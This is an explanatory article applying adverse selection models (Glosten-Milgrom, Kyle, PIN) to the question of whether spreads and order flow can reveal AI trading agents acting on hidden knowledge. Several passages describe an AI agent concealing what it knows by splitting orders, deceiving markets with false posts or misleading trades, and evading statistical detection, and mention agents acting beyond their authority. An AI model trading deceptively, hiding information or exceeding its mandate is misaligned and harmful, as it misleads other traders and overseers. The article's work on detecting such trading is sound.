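# Can adverse selection models reveal when an AI agent trades on hidden knowledge?

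## What does it mean for an AI agent to trade on hidden knowledge?

Adverse selection models describe how prices behave when some traders know more than the people who quote prices to them. Economists developed the main ones in the 1980s with stock exchanges in mind, where a dealer who offers to buy and sell shares all day will sometimes trade with a company insider. The models connect hidden knowledge to things anyone can observe, both the gap between buying and selling prices (the spread) and how far the price moves when orders come in. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to take actions such as placing orders, can also have information that other traders lack. This raises the question of whether spreads and price movements could show that an agent is trading on such information.

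The question is now practical because AI agents trade with real money. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 the American broker Robinhood gave its roughly 29 million customers access to trading agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents. *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (The News International, 2026) adds the German broker Scalable Capital to this list and notes a warning from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, that trading agents can act beyond their authority. Researchers have also proposed using markets to get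 true answers out of AI systems, and in those markets the organiser wants to find the hidden knowledge.

### A contract that pays a dollar or nothing

The simplest place to study the problem is a prediction market, an exchange for contracts on future events. Each contract pays out at settlement, $1 if a stated event happens (YES) and $0 if it does not (NO). Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, describe how this works on Kalshi, an American exchange where prices run from 1 to 99 cents. At a price of 60 cents, the buyer of YES deposits 60 cents, the buyer of NO deposits the other 40, and the winner collects the dollar.

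The price of such a contract has a natural reading as a probability. Someone who gives the event a 70% chance expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, and so gains by buying below that price and selling above it. Trades of this sort pull the price to somewhere among the traders' beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when it lands on the average belief. In their basic model a trader with wealth *y*, who believes the probability is *q*, buys the following number of contracts at price *π*:

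*x* = *y*(*q* − *π*) / (*π*(1 − *π*))

A negative number means a sale. Demand is proportional to the gap between belief and price, so if wealth is independent of belief, purchases equal sales exactly when *π* equals the mean of *q*.

That result assumes that traders' attitude to risk follows logarithmic utility, and the economist Charles Manski had objected that other assumptions give other answers. Suppose traders are indifferent to risk and stake everything they own. At 33 cents, a given sum buys twice as many YES contracts as NO contracts, so the market balances only if two thirds of equally wealthy traders think YES is worth less than 33 cents. The price is then a percentile of traders' estimates, and the average estimate could be noticeably higher or lower. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that with ordinary aversion to risk, the gap between the price and the average is usually small, though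 it grows when traders disagree widely and when the price is close to $0 or $1.

The average belief can also be wrong. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. It estimated that a political contract priced at 70 cents on Kalshi a week before settlement had about an 83% chance of paying out. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) studied 23 million sports trades on Kalshi and found that prices matched outcomes well in the middle of a contract's life but less well near its end. A price far from the true probability may therefore reflect ordinary miscalibration rather than hidden knowledge.

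### The market maker's problem

A market maker is a person or program that stands ready to buy and sell at quoted prices. A maker who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening might quote 48 and 52 cents. Anyone can then sell the maker a contract at 48 cents (the bid) or buy one at 52 cents (the ask). The 4-cent gap is the bid-ask spread.

In this example, most of the maker's customers are noise traders, whose orders carry no information about what the contract will pay. They buy the contract at 52 cents or sell it at 48 when it is worth 50 on average, so the maker earns an average of 2 cents per trade. A customer who already knows that the event will happen buys at 52 and collects a dollar at settlement. The maker loses 48 cents, which is what she earns on average from 24 noise trades. If the customer knew that the event would not happen, he would sell to her at 48, and she would lose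 the same amount because the contract would be worthless.

Economists call this problem adverse selection. The people who accept the maker's prices are disproportionately those who know the prices are wrong, and she cannot refuse them because she cannot tell them apart from her other customers. With quotes of 48 and 52, she breaks even if one customer in 25 knows the answer. If the share is any higher, she has to widen the spread or stop quoting. The idea goes back to a 1971 article by Bagehot, a pseudonym of the financial analyst Jack Treynor. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes his point that a maker survives only if her gains from the uninformed exceed her losses to the informed. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) turned the idea into a formal model and showed that a spread appears even when the maker has no costs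 and competition holds her profit to zero.

The maker can also learn from order flow, the stream of her customers' buy and sell orders. Net order flow is buys minus sells, so if customers buy 30 contracts and sell 20 in one hour, it is 10. Noise traders could produce that imbalance by chance, but a customer who knows the answer is YES would buy every time, so the maker raises her quotes to 51 and 55. The price has moved 3 cents on a net flow of 10 contracts, so the price impact is 0.3 cents per contract. Economists also call this Kyle's lambda, after Kyle (1985). *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* models market makers who see only the sum of everyone's orders and never learn who placed which.

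In this literature, an informed trader is anyone who knows more about what a contract will pay than the price reflects. An insider is an informed trader whose advantage comes from information others cannot get. Glosten and Milgrom allow that their informed traders may simply be good at processing public information, and Bartlett and O'Hara also count a trader's own research. The maker in the example loses her 48 cents whether or not the trader is an insider, so neither the spread nor price impact can distinguish an AI agent that has seen a confidential memo from one that has read the public filings more carefully than everyone else.

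### Who loses to an informed trader?

An informed trader can profit only if somebody takes the other side, and it is hard to explain why anybody would. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) opens with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the season and wonders whether to speculate on it. If all traders have already made the trades they wanted for other reasons, such as insurance, and agree on how to interpret new evidence, their only remaining motive is the hope of a favourable bet. But the person on the other side has the same motive, so his willingness to accept is evidence that the bet is a bad one. Milgrom and Stokey proved that, under these conditions, no trade takes place if traders dislike risk and it is common knowledge that everyone finds the trade acceptable (each knows it, each knows that the others know it, and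 so on).

In their worked example, two people consider an even-money bet of one dollar. Each has a private clue that, taken alone, puts the odds at two to one in its owner's favour, so a naive pair would bet. A more careful person works out which clues would have made the other refuse, and rules those out if the other accepts. When both reason this way, only one case remains in which both would accept, and in that case the odds are exactly even. Anyone even slightly averse to risk then declines.

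In real markets, the losing side often consists of noise traders, such as people who sell shares because they need the cash, whatever they think of the company. Glosten and Milgrom include such differences in need in their model, and remark that without them the spread would be wide enough to stop all trade. People don't buy Super Bowl contracts to meet needs like these. Bartlett and O'Hara find that the losers in prediction markets are people who have an opinion about the outcome but no specific information on it, and who tend to overpay for YES on Kalshi. In Kyle's model, noise traders' random orders also help the insider, because they keep market makers from recognising the insider's orders.

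The other possible loser is a sponsor who pays for the information. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, noted that the no-trade argument threatens any market meant to gather information, and described a case in which an ordinary market fails completely because one person knows something about an event and everyone else is aware of knowing nothing about it. No one will bet against that person, so the market never acquires the information. An AI agent that alone knows the answer to a question would be in the same position. Hanson proposes an automated market maker funded by a sponsor. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, explains that a rational trader can expect to profit from trading with it without finding anyone to make a matching bet. The logarithmic version, usually shortened to LMSR, moves the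 price by a fixed formula and can lose only a bounded amount.

### Being informed, concealing and deceiving

In the trading models, an AI agent counts as informed if its orders predict the payoff better than the current price does, which requires no claim about the agent's inner life. It trades on hidden knowledge if those orders depend on information that it has not disclosed and that the price does not yet reflect. This includes information the agent has not disclosed only because nobody asked.

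Concealing knowledge requires more than being better informed than the market. Suppose an agent's analysis of weather data puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% while the rain contract trades at 52 cents. If the agent buys and publishes its forecast in the same minute, it is better informed but hides nothing. If it keeps the forecast to itself and spreads its purchases over the day in small orders so that others have trouble inferring what it has found, it is concealing its knowledge. The insider in Kyle's model behaves much like this. He considers how his own orders will move the price and trades so that the price reflects his information only gradually. He makes no false statement, and his orders still push the price towards the asset's true value.

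A deceptive agent tries to make others believe something false. It could post that the sky will stay clear, or sell a few rain contracts to push the price down before buying many more. Even a trader who knows nothing about the weather can deceive others by starting a rumour. Experiments with language models can distinguish withholding information from direct deception, and *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) scores the two separately.

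These kinds of behaviour affect market signals differently. The spread and price impact respond to informed trading whether or not the trader is secretive, but skilled concealment weakens both signals. A trader who deceives can temporarily make the order flow point the wrong way, so anyone who infers what the trader knows from the direction of trade will reach the opposite conclusion.

### Presence, content and identity

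A market observer might want to learn whether someone holds private knowledge (presence), what they know (content), or who they are (identity). A case from early 2026 shows how different these can be. Kalshi listed a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, and 888,006 contracts changed hands in the week before it settled at NO. Bartlett and O'Hara recount the Wall Street Journal's later finding that Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and that fraternity brothers traded on what they heard. As they bought NO, the price of YES fell from roughly 70 cents to 30.

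The one-sided buying was evidence that hidden knowledge was present, though weak evidence taken alone. Uninformed orders can also arrive in one-sided runs, for instance when an algorithm splits a large order into many pieces or when a crowd shares the same hunch. The direction of the buying revealed part of the content, that the answer was probably NO, but not the reason for it. A price of 30 cents also still implied a substantial chance of an event that the family's plans had ruled out. Identifying who was trading took newspaper reporting, because Kalshi's public data do not identify accounts across markets.

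The classic models can't identify who is trading because they assume traders are anonymous. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, traders arrive one at a time, and in Kyle's, market makers see only the total order flow. Identifying a trader takes account records or information from outside the market. Roberts reports that Robinhood gives each AI agent a dedicated account and lets the customer choose the model behind it. The broker can therefore tell an agent's orders from its owner's. But a dedicated account doesn't show whether the knowledge behind a trade came from the model or from the person who gave it instructions, and thousands of separate accounts may run on the same model.

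## What does the bid-ask spread say about hidden knowledge?

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a market maker who knows what share of her customers are informed can calculate exactly how wide the spread should be. The calculation is a few lines long for a contract that pays $1 or nothing.

Let *p* be the maker's estimate that the event will happen, and let *μ* be the share of customers who already know the answer. Customers arrive one at a time and trade one contract each. The informed buy if the answer is YES and sell if it is NO, while noise traders buy or sell with equal probability whatever the price. Competition forces the maker to quote an ask *A* at which she expects to break even. The next customer is an informed buyer with probability *μp*, and he costs her 1 − *A*. With probability (1 − *μ*)/2 the next customer is a noise trader who buys, which earns her *A* − *p* on average. She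 breaks even when the two balance:

*μp*(1 − *A*) = ½(1 − *μ*)(*A* − *p*)

Solving for *A*, and doing the same for the bid *B*, gives:

*A* = *p*(1 + *μ*) / (1 + *μ*(2*p* − 1))

*B* = *p*(1 − *μ*) / (1 − *μ*(2*p* − 1))

When *p* is 0.5, the ask is (1 + *μ*)/2 and the bid is (1 − *μ*)/2, so the spread equals *μ*. If 4% of customers are informed, she quotes 48 and 52 cents, as in the earlier example, and if 20% are informed, she quotes 40 and 60 cents.

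The ask is also the probability the market maker will assign to the event after someone buys. If she starts at 50% and one customer in five is informed, a purchase should raise her estimate to 60%, so she charges 60 cents. The spread therefore measures how much a single order would change her estimate. This depends on the price as well as on *μ*, because she learns little from an order when the event is already close to certain. With a 20% informed share, the spread is 20 cents when *p* is 0.5 but only about 7 cents when *p* is 0.9. Comparisons of spreads across contracts have to adjust for price, or contracts on unlikely events will seem to have fewer informed traders than they do.

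### The spread reflects what the maker believes

The *μ* in these formulas is the maker's own estimate of the share of informed customers. Glosten and Milgrom assume that this estimate is correct because their maker knows how likely informed and uninformed customers are to arrive. If she thinks the share is 4% when it is really 20%, she still quotes 48 and 52, and she loses an average of 8 cents on every trade. An insider nobody suspects therefore does not widen the spread. A rumour that an AI agent has access to confidential documents could widen it even if no such agent exists.

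*Chasing Private Information* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2017) points out that most signals drawn from theory, including the spread and price impact, rest on the assumption that everyone knows informed traders are present. In its sample of prosecuted insider trades, spreads were narrower than usual on days when insiders traded.

The spread also includes amounts unrelated to information, such as the maker's costs and any profit. Glosten and Milgrom suggest a way to separate these from the part due to adverse selection. When the spread only covers costs, transaction prices bounce between bid and ask, so a rise tends to be followed by a fall. When it comes purely from adverse selection, each trade moves the maker's estimate to the price just paid, so prices don't tend to bounce back. The amount of bouncing therefore gives some evidence of how much of the spread is due to informed trading, although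 the calculation also requires knowing how much public news arrived between trades.

The spread is even harder to interpret when the market makers are themselves learning programs. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, had pairs of programs learn by trial and error what to charge a million successive customers, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The programs charged more when they faced adverse selection. They also added a markup above the break-even price, and this markup was larger when there was no adverse selection. When the experimenters raised the cost of adverse selection after training, the programs quickly raised their prices, but when the experimenters lowered it, the programs left their prices unchanged. A wide spread set by such a program could therefore remain after the informed trading that caused it has stopped.

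Even when the maker's beliefs are correct, the spread does not stay wide for long. Each purchase multiplies the odds of YES by (1 + *μ*)/(1 − *μ*), and each sale divides them by the same amount, so her estimate depends only on net order flow. Suppose the answer is YES and she starts at 50%. She needs about 150 trades on average to reach 95% with a 10% informed share, and about 40 with a 20% share. Doubling the informed share doubles the opening spread but makes it disappear roughly four times as fast. An observer who arrives late may find a narrow spread because many informed traders have already traded.

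In some markets, new information keeps arriving, so the market maker never fully learns the asset's value. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* extends the model to an asset whose value moves at random, and finds that the share of informed traders then has no effect on the spread in the long run. When few traders are informed, a given purchase is unlikely to come from one of them. But the maker has also learned little from past orders, so if the purchase does come from an informed trader, the true value is probably far above the maker's estimate. These two effects cancel exactly. A sudden increase in informed traders widens the spread only temporarily, so a change in the spread is better evidence of informed trading than its level.

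### When the maker doubts that anyone is informed

In practice, the market maker often doesn't know whether anyone has private information. *Price Trade Size and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) models this uncertainty by letting private information arrive on some days and not on others. The market maker then has to infer from the same orders both whether an informed trader is present and whether the news is good or bad.

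Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents and the market maker thinks there is a 10% chance that an insider is present. An insider who is present makes half of all trades and always trades in the right direction. So 75% of orders will be buys if the insider is present and the answer is YES, 25% if the insider is present and the answer is NO, and 50% if there is no insider.

The probability of five buys in a row is 1/32, or about 3%, if there is no insider, and 0.75⁵, or about 24%, if an insider knows the answer is YES. Weighting these by the starting chances (90% for no insider and 5% for each kind of insider) gives about a 30% chance that an insider is present and a price of about 65 cents. The table shows the same calculation for other sequences and the spread the maker would quote next.

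| Orders so far | Chance an insider is present | Estimated value | Next spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50 cents | 5 cents |
| Five buys | 30% | 65 cents | 11 cents |
| Four buys and one sell | 13% | 56 cents | 6 cents |
| Five buys and five sells | 3% | 50 cents | 1 cent |
| Ten buys | 76% | 88 cents | 11 cents |

If one of the five orders is a sell, the chance of an insider falls from 30% to 13%, barely above where it started. An insider who knows the answer is YES never sells, so a noise trader must have placed that order.

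The market maker opens with a spread of only 5 cents because she is unsure whether the insider is there. If she knew he was, she would open with a spread of 50 cents, and five buys would take her estimate above 99%. Her doubt lets him trade on far better terms. She would also open with a 5-cent spread if she were certain that 5% of her customers were informed, so you can't tell from the opening quotes whether there is a small, steady amount of informed trading or a small chance of a great deal of it.

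Later spreads are no easier to interpret. The spread is about 11 cents after both five and ten buys, although the chance that an insider is present rises from 30% to 76%. By the tenth buy the maker is fairly sure of the answer, so another order changes her estimate less. To judge whether an insider is present, an observer needs the sequence of orders as well as the spread.

Easley and O'Hara (1992), in *Time and the Process of Security Price Adjustment*, showed that the time between trades also affects the spread when the market maker is unsure whether anyone has private information. An insider with news wants to trade on it, so a period without trades suggests that nobody has any, and the market maker can narrow the spread.

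### Estimating the probability of informed trading

An outside observer does not know the maker's beliefs, but might recover similar numbers from records of past trades. Easley and colleagues (1996), in *Liquidity, Information, and Infrequently Traded Stocks*, proposed a way to do this and applied it to shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The result is called PIN, the probability of informed trading:

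PIN = *αk* / (*αk* + *b* + *s*)

Here *α* is the chance that private news arrives on a given day, *k* is the average number of informed trades on a day with news, and *b* and *s* are the average numbers of uninformed buys and sells per day. The numerator is the expected number of informed trades, and the denominator is the expected number of all trades. PIN is an estimate of the share of trades that are informed. A market maker with the same estimate would open a 50-cent contract with a spread of that size.

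The model needs only daily counts of buys and sells, usually for a year. It assumes that uninformed orders arrive at their usual rates on a day without news, that good news brings extra buys, and that bad news brings extra sells. A computer then searches for the combination of *α*, *k*, *b*, *s* and the share of news that is good under which the observed counts are most probable.

Duarte, Hu and Young published estimates for one thinly traded stock using 1993 data. They put the chance of news at 23% a day and expected 10.5 informed trades on a news day, along with 5.5 uninformed buys and 5.7 uninformed sells every day. PIN is the expected number of informed trades a day (23% of 10.5, or 2.4) divided by the expected total of 13.6, which is about 0.18.

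The same estimates can be used to calculate the probability that private news arrived on a particular day, but heavy trading alone can make that probability high. On 12 January 1993, the stock had a nearly balanced 14 buys and 12 sells, and the estimated probability of private news was 94%. The next day's trading was much more one-sided, with 4 buys and 12 sells, but the probability was only 46%. The probability was higher on the first day because there were more trades. The model assumes that uninformed trading has a constant average rate, so it can only account for a very busy day as a day with news.

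Duarte, Hu and Young (2018) tested how far this problem extends in *A comparison of some structural models of private information arrival*, using New York Stock Exchange shares from 1993 to 2012. For ExxonMobil in 2012, the PIN model implied that 95% of days without private news would have between 61,779 and 62,759 trades, but 95% of all days actually had between 34,960 and 103,778. They then compared the model's daily probabilities of private news with a crude rule that flags every day with above-average trading and ignores whether the orders are buys or sells. For the median stock, the rule explained about 59% of the variation in those probabilities, and above 70% after 2006. Adding price movements and the imbalance between buys and sells explained hardly any more.

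A serious objection to using the probability of informed trading (PIN) as a sign of hidden knowledge is that trading volume also rises when investors disagree, rebalance their portfolios or sell for tax reasons. If thousands of AI agents rebalanced their owners' portfolios on the same morning, the model would probably classify it as a day with private news even if none of them had private information.

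Researchers have tried to repair the model by letting uninformed trading vary. In 2009 Duarte and Young added days on which buys and sells both surge, but Duarte and colleagues found that this version still largely tracked volume. They found the same problem, in the later years of their data, with a 2008 version by Easley, O'Hara and two co-authors in which the chance of private news changes over time. Duarte and colleagues' own generalised version lets the level of uninformed trading vary continuously from day to day. Measures of trading volume explain less than a tenth of the variation in its estimates for the median stock, while order imbalance and price movements explain much more. The objection therefore applies to the original model's assumption about uninformed trading, and does not show that buys and sells contain no information.

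A more basic doubt is whether orders alone can ever reveal how much private information traders have. Duarte and colleagues discuss an argument by Back, Crotty and Li that market makers offer worse terms where they fear private information, and that informed traders respond by trading less. Two stocks could then have similar order flow but very different amounts of private information. An alternative model by Odders-White and Ready uses prices as well. If a daytime price rise came from private news that becomes public after the close, the price tends to keep rising overnight, whereas a rise caused by noise traders tends to reverse. This model did somewhat better than the generalised PIN in tests by Duarte and colleagues. By contrast, *ForesightFlow* (2026), a proposal for scoring information leaks in prediction markets, argues that order-book data alone can reveal informed trading in real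 time.

PIN also needs a long trading record. Duarte and colleagues required at least 200 days of data per stock each year, while a contract on whether someone will attend an event may trade for only a week. Even a good estimate for a stock measures only how often private news arrives over the year, not what the news was or who had it.

### When too many traders are informed

As the informed share grows, the spread can become so wide that trade stops, but only if uninformed traders refuse bad prices. The noise traders in the formulas above trade at any price, so even if 90% of customers were informed, the maker could quote 5 and 95 cents and recover her losses from the remaining 10%.

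In a more realistic model, noise traders don't trade when the price is bad. Suppose the event has a 50% chance of happening, and noise traders' personal valuations of the contract are spread evenly between $0 and $1 because some need cash now and others want to save. As the maker raises her ask, she earns more from each noise trader who buys, but fewer of them buy. The break-even spread becomes *μ*/(1 − *μ*). The spread is 25 cents when 20% of traders are informed and 50 cents when one third are. When half are informed, the spread is $1, and no noise trader will accept either price.

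A market in an unlikely event can close at a much lower share of informed customers. If the event has a 10% chance and customers' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 20 cents, the market maker cannot find a break-even ask once about 13% of customers are informed. One side of the market can also close while the other stays open. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, when 30% of customers were informed, there was no workable ask but there was still a workable bid.

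A closed market tends to stay closed because the maker learns from trades. Without them, she cannot find out that the danger has passed, so she must wait until the insiders leave or the information comes out some other way. For an observer, the closure is evidence that makers fear informed trading, but it also cuts off the orders that could have revealed what the informed traders know. Glosten and Milgrom note that everyone could gain if the maker accepted losses on some trades and recovered them on others.

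Prediction markets seem especially exposed to this kind of failure. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a 1991 model by Hyun Song Shin in which a bookmaker withdraws once insider trading becomes common enough, and they argue that standard theory predicts market makers will likewise withdraw from Kalshi contracts about a single company or person. But market makers stay, because customers who overpay for YES contracts cover their losses to informed traders.

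### Each informed trader acts as if he trades once

In these models, an observer can infer hidden knowledge from orders because informed traders follow a simple rule. Glosten and Milgrom allow an informed trader to place several orders, but each time he reaches the front of the queue, he buys if the contract is worth more than the ask and sells if it is worth less than the bid. He does not consider how today's purchase will affect the price he pays tomorrow.

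That assumption matters in the example with the uncertain maker. After four buys, an insider who knows the answer is YES could sell one contract for 56 cents. He would give up 44 cents at settlement, but he would cut the price of his next purchase from 65 cents to 59 and remove much of the maker's suspicion. If he planned to buy enough contracts afterwards, the savings could cover that loss. An AI agent that places many orders in the same market can make this calculation, whereas the informed traders in Glosten and Milgrom's model never do.

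## How does an insider hide in the order flow, and what does price impact then measure?

An insider who knows that his purchases push up the price will buy less than he otherwise would. Kyle built his 1985 model around this restraint. The model has one insider, who knows exactly what an asset is worth, and competition again holds the market makers' average profit to zero. The calculation is simplest when everyone trades just once.

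### One round of trading

Before trading, the market maker's best estimate of the asset's value is *p*₀. The true value *v* is normally distributed around that estimate with variance Σ, so √Σ is the typical size of her error. Noise traders' net order *u* is also normally distributed, with mean zero and variance *σ*². The insider sees *v* but not *u*, and chooses an order *x*. The maker sees the total, *y* = *x* + *u*, and sets the price equal to the value she expects given *y*.

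Suppose her rule is *p* = *p*₀ + *λy*. Noise orders average zero, so the insider expects to pay *p*₀ + *λx* per unit and to earn:

(*v* − *p*₀ − *λx*)*x*

A larger order gets the insider more units but raises the price of all of them. His profit is highest when he trades in proportion to the maker's error, *x* = *β*(*v* − *p*₀), with *β* = 1/(2*λ*).

The maker has to choose *λ* so that her price is right on average for any order flow she might see. With normal distributions, the correct slope is the covariance of value and order flow divided by the variance of order flow:

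*λ* = *β*Σ / (*β*²Σ + *σ*²)

Only one pair of positive values satisfies both conditions:

*β* = *σ*/√Σ

*λ* = √Σ/(2*σ*)

Suppose a share is priced at $100, the maker's typical error is $10, and noise traders' net order is typically 1,000 shares in either direction. Then *λ* is 0.005, so each share of net buying raises the price by half a cent, and *β* is 100, so an insider who knows the share is worth $115 buys 1,500 shares. His order raises the price by $7.50 on average, so he gains $7.50 a share, or $11,250. If he bought 2,000 shares, he would expect to pay $110 each and make only $10,000. If he bought 3,000, he would expect to push the price to $115 and make nothing.

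The price therefore moves, on average, only half the distance to the true value. The maker can't fix this by adding another $7.50, because she doesn't know who placed the order. In equilibrium the insider's orders vary as much as the noise traders', so her best guess is that half of any net order came from him. After the round, half of the variance Σ remains, and her typical error has fallen from $10 to about $7.10.

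Order flow also gives imperfect evidence of what the insider knows. When the share is worth $115, he buys 1,500 shares. There is about a 7% chance that noise traders sell more than that, in which case the price falls. Across all the values the share might have, net order flow points in the right direction three times out of four.

More noise trading leaves the price just as accurate. If noise traders' typical net order doubled to 2,000 shares, *λ* would halve, and the insider would double both his order and his profit. The price would still move halfway to the true value.

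### Spreading the trades over a day

With several rounds of trading, a purchase in one round also raises the price the insider pays in later rounds, so he holds back early and trades harder towards the end. Kyle solved this game for any number of rounds, then shrank the time between rounds to zero so that trading became continuous. In that limit, the variance of the true value given what the maker knows falls at a steady rate, with half left at midday and a quarter left three quarters of the way through the day. The price reaches the true value at the close. The insider's average profit is twice what he makes in the single-round game, $10,000 instead of $5,000 in the example.

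Price impact stays constant through the day in this version because the insider could exploit any predictable change. Suppose *λ* were 0.01 in the morning and 0.005 in the afternoon. He could buy 1,000 shares in small pieces in the morning, which would raise the price by $10, and pay an average of $5 above the starting price. Selling them in the afternoon would lower the price by only $5, so he would receive an average of $7.50 above the starting price. He would make $2,500 without using any information about the share, and his profit would grow without limit as he traded more. If *λ* were going to rise instead, he would do all his trading before it did.

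The day's totals show most clearly how he hides. In the continuous market *λ* is √Σ/*σ*, or 0.01 if 1,000 shares is now the noise traders' typical net order for the whole day. To bring the price from $100 to $115, the total net order must reach 1,500 shares by the close. If noise traders sell 1,000 shares over the day, the insider buys 2,500. If they buy 2,000, he sells 500 on balance, despite his good news, because they have pushed the price above $115. The total is 1,500 either way, which noise traders alone could easily have produced.

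In any short interval, the insider's trades are small compared with the noise trades. Kyle explains that the insider still determines the closing price because his trades are correlated from one period to the next, while noise trades are not. *Financial equilibrium with asymmetric information and random horizon* (2016) calls such trading inconspicuous, meaning that total order flow has the same distribution as noise trades alone, and finds that this also holds when trading ends at a random time.

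A share with a bell curve of possible values differs from a contract that pays a dollar or nothing. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, describes a 2004 model of such two-outcome contracts by Kerry Back and Shmuel Baruch. One patient insider faces market makers who quote a bid and an ask. He randomises between trading and waiting, so to the market makers informed orders arrive at random, as Glosten and Milgrom assumed. When uninformed orders are small and frequent, the spread is roughly twice *λ* times the order size, so in this setting the spread and price impact carry the same information.

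### What price impact identifies

Price impact, *λ*, depends on the ratio of private information to noise. It is 0.005 if the typical pricing error is $10 and the typical noise is 1,000 shares, or if the error is $1 and the noise is 100 shares. To work out the amount of private information from *λ*, an observer needs a separate estimate of the noise.

Like the spread, *λ* reflects only what the maker believes. She sets it before the insider's order arrives, so it is the same whether he knows the share is worth $130 or knows the current price is right.

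The market maker can lose a lot of money by underestimating the insider. Suppose she thinks her typical error is $2 when it is really $10. She sets *λ* at 0.001, and an insider who knows the share is worth $115 buys 7,500 shares and expects to make $56,250. An observer would get no warning from the low price impact, but would get one from the size of the order, which is more than seven times the noise traders' typical net order. After a few such orders, the market maker would probably revise her estimate.

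Other factors can change *λ* while the information stays the same. *λ* depends on how often people trade, and in the example it is 0.005 with a single round and 0.01 with continuous trading. It also depends on the maker's goals. *Phase Transitions in Kyle's Model with Market Maker Profit Incentives* (Lehalle, Neuman and Shlomov, 2021) models a maker who cares about her revenue from the spread as well as about an accurate price. As revenue gets more weight in the model, *λ* falls and the spread grows. With enough weight, *λ* reaches zero, and the price depends only on whether net orders are buys or sells.

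A rising or falling *λ* is just as ambiguous. *Trading constraints in continuous-time Kyle models* (2022) lists models in which *λ* tends to fall over time because the end date is random or the insider dislikes risk, and one in which it tends to rise because the amount of noise trading varies. Random end dates matter for event contracts, many of which can settle at any moment. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* notes that an insider without a known deadline has no urgent need to use up his information, so it is unclear whether the price ever fully reflects it.

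Insiders can also choose when and where to trade. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), in *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?*, argue that insiders trade more aggressively when price impact is low, so measured *λ* can be lower on the days they trade. An insider may also be able to trade many related contracts at once, such as options on the same share. Keller and Tseng (2026), in *An Infinite-Dimensional Insider Trading Game*, extend the model to this case. The market maker learns from the orders in all the contracts together, so an order in one can move the prices of others. A *λ* measured in a single contract misses the effect on those other prices.

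### Can an observer tell that an insider is there?

Kyle's market makers know that an insider is trading, but an outside observer may not. In the one-round game, the variance of net order flow gives the observer some evidence. Without an insider, the variance is *σ*². An insider's orders double it, raising the typical net order from 1,000 shares to about 1,400.

Kyle does not work out how strong this evidence is, but it follows from his formulas. An observer who knows *σ* and sees a net order *y* should multiply the odds that an insider is present by:

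e^(*y*²/4*σ*²) / √2

A net order of zero multiplies the odds that an insider is present by 0.71, which is weak evidence against one. An order of 1,500 shares multiplies the odds by only 1.24, even though the insider with the $115 share would buy that amount. An order of 3,000 multiplies them by 6.7, but orders that large are rare. When an insider is present, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by an average of ½(1 − ln 2), or about 0.153, per round. Starting from even odds, it takes about 20 independent rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1. When there is no insider, it takes about 31 rounds to reach the same odds that none is present.

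These rounds have to be independent, so the insider needs new information in each. One secret about one event provides only a single round, but twenty contracts on which the same AI agent had inside knowledge would be enough if the noise in each were known.

Knowing the noise level is the harder requirement. Noise traders alone, with a typical net order of 1,400 shares, produce exactly the same distribution of order flow as an insider hiding among noise traders whose typical net order is 1,000. An observer who doesn't know the noise level can't tell the two cases apart, no matter how many rounds they watch. The probability of informed trading (PIN) has a similar weakness, since it can count a surge in ordinary trading as private news.

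More frequent trading weakens the evidence further. If the day has 100 rounds, Kyle's equations imply that the insider raises the variance of order flow by only about 1% in the opening round. In the continuous market, total order flow has exactly the same distribution with or without him, so the test cannot detect him.

When trading happens in separate rounds, the insider leaves some evidence in the order flow near the deadline. In the final round he has no later trades to protect, so he trades as he would in a one-round game and doubles the variance of order flow compared with noise trading alone. The variance is about 1.29 times the noise variance in the third-to-last round and 1.45 times in the second-to-last, however many rounds came earlier. An observer looking for an insider should therefore pay most attention to the last trades before the answer comes out.

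Comparing the closing price with the settlement value can provide much stronger evidence. In the continuous market, the price reaches the true value by the close if an insider is trading. If the market maker wrongly believes there is an insider, the price follows the noise trades and typically misses the true value by about $14 in the example. A price that reaches the true value before any public information about it appears is therefore good evidence that someone knew, even if the order flow looked ordinary throughout. In real markets, public news also moves prices towards the true value, so the observer has to establish what the public knew and when.

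### Competing insiders

Several insiders who know the same thing find it much harder to hide. Each limits his order to protect his own profit but ignores how it reduces the others' profits. If *M* insiders know the value *v* in the one-round game, each buys (*v* − *p*₀)/((*M* + 1)*λ*), and together they move the price *M*/(*M* + 1) of the way from *p*₀ to *v*. The table applies this to the $100 share.

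| Insiders | Private information revealed | Price impact *λ* | Variance of order flow (noise alone = 1) | Rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.0050 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.0047 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.0040 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.0030 | 10 | 1 |

Price impact, *λ*, falls as insiders join, even though informed orders make up more of the total, so a low *λ* in this market does not mean that few traders are informed. The variance of order flow is the better signal here, and with nine insiders a single round is typically enough to detect them.

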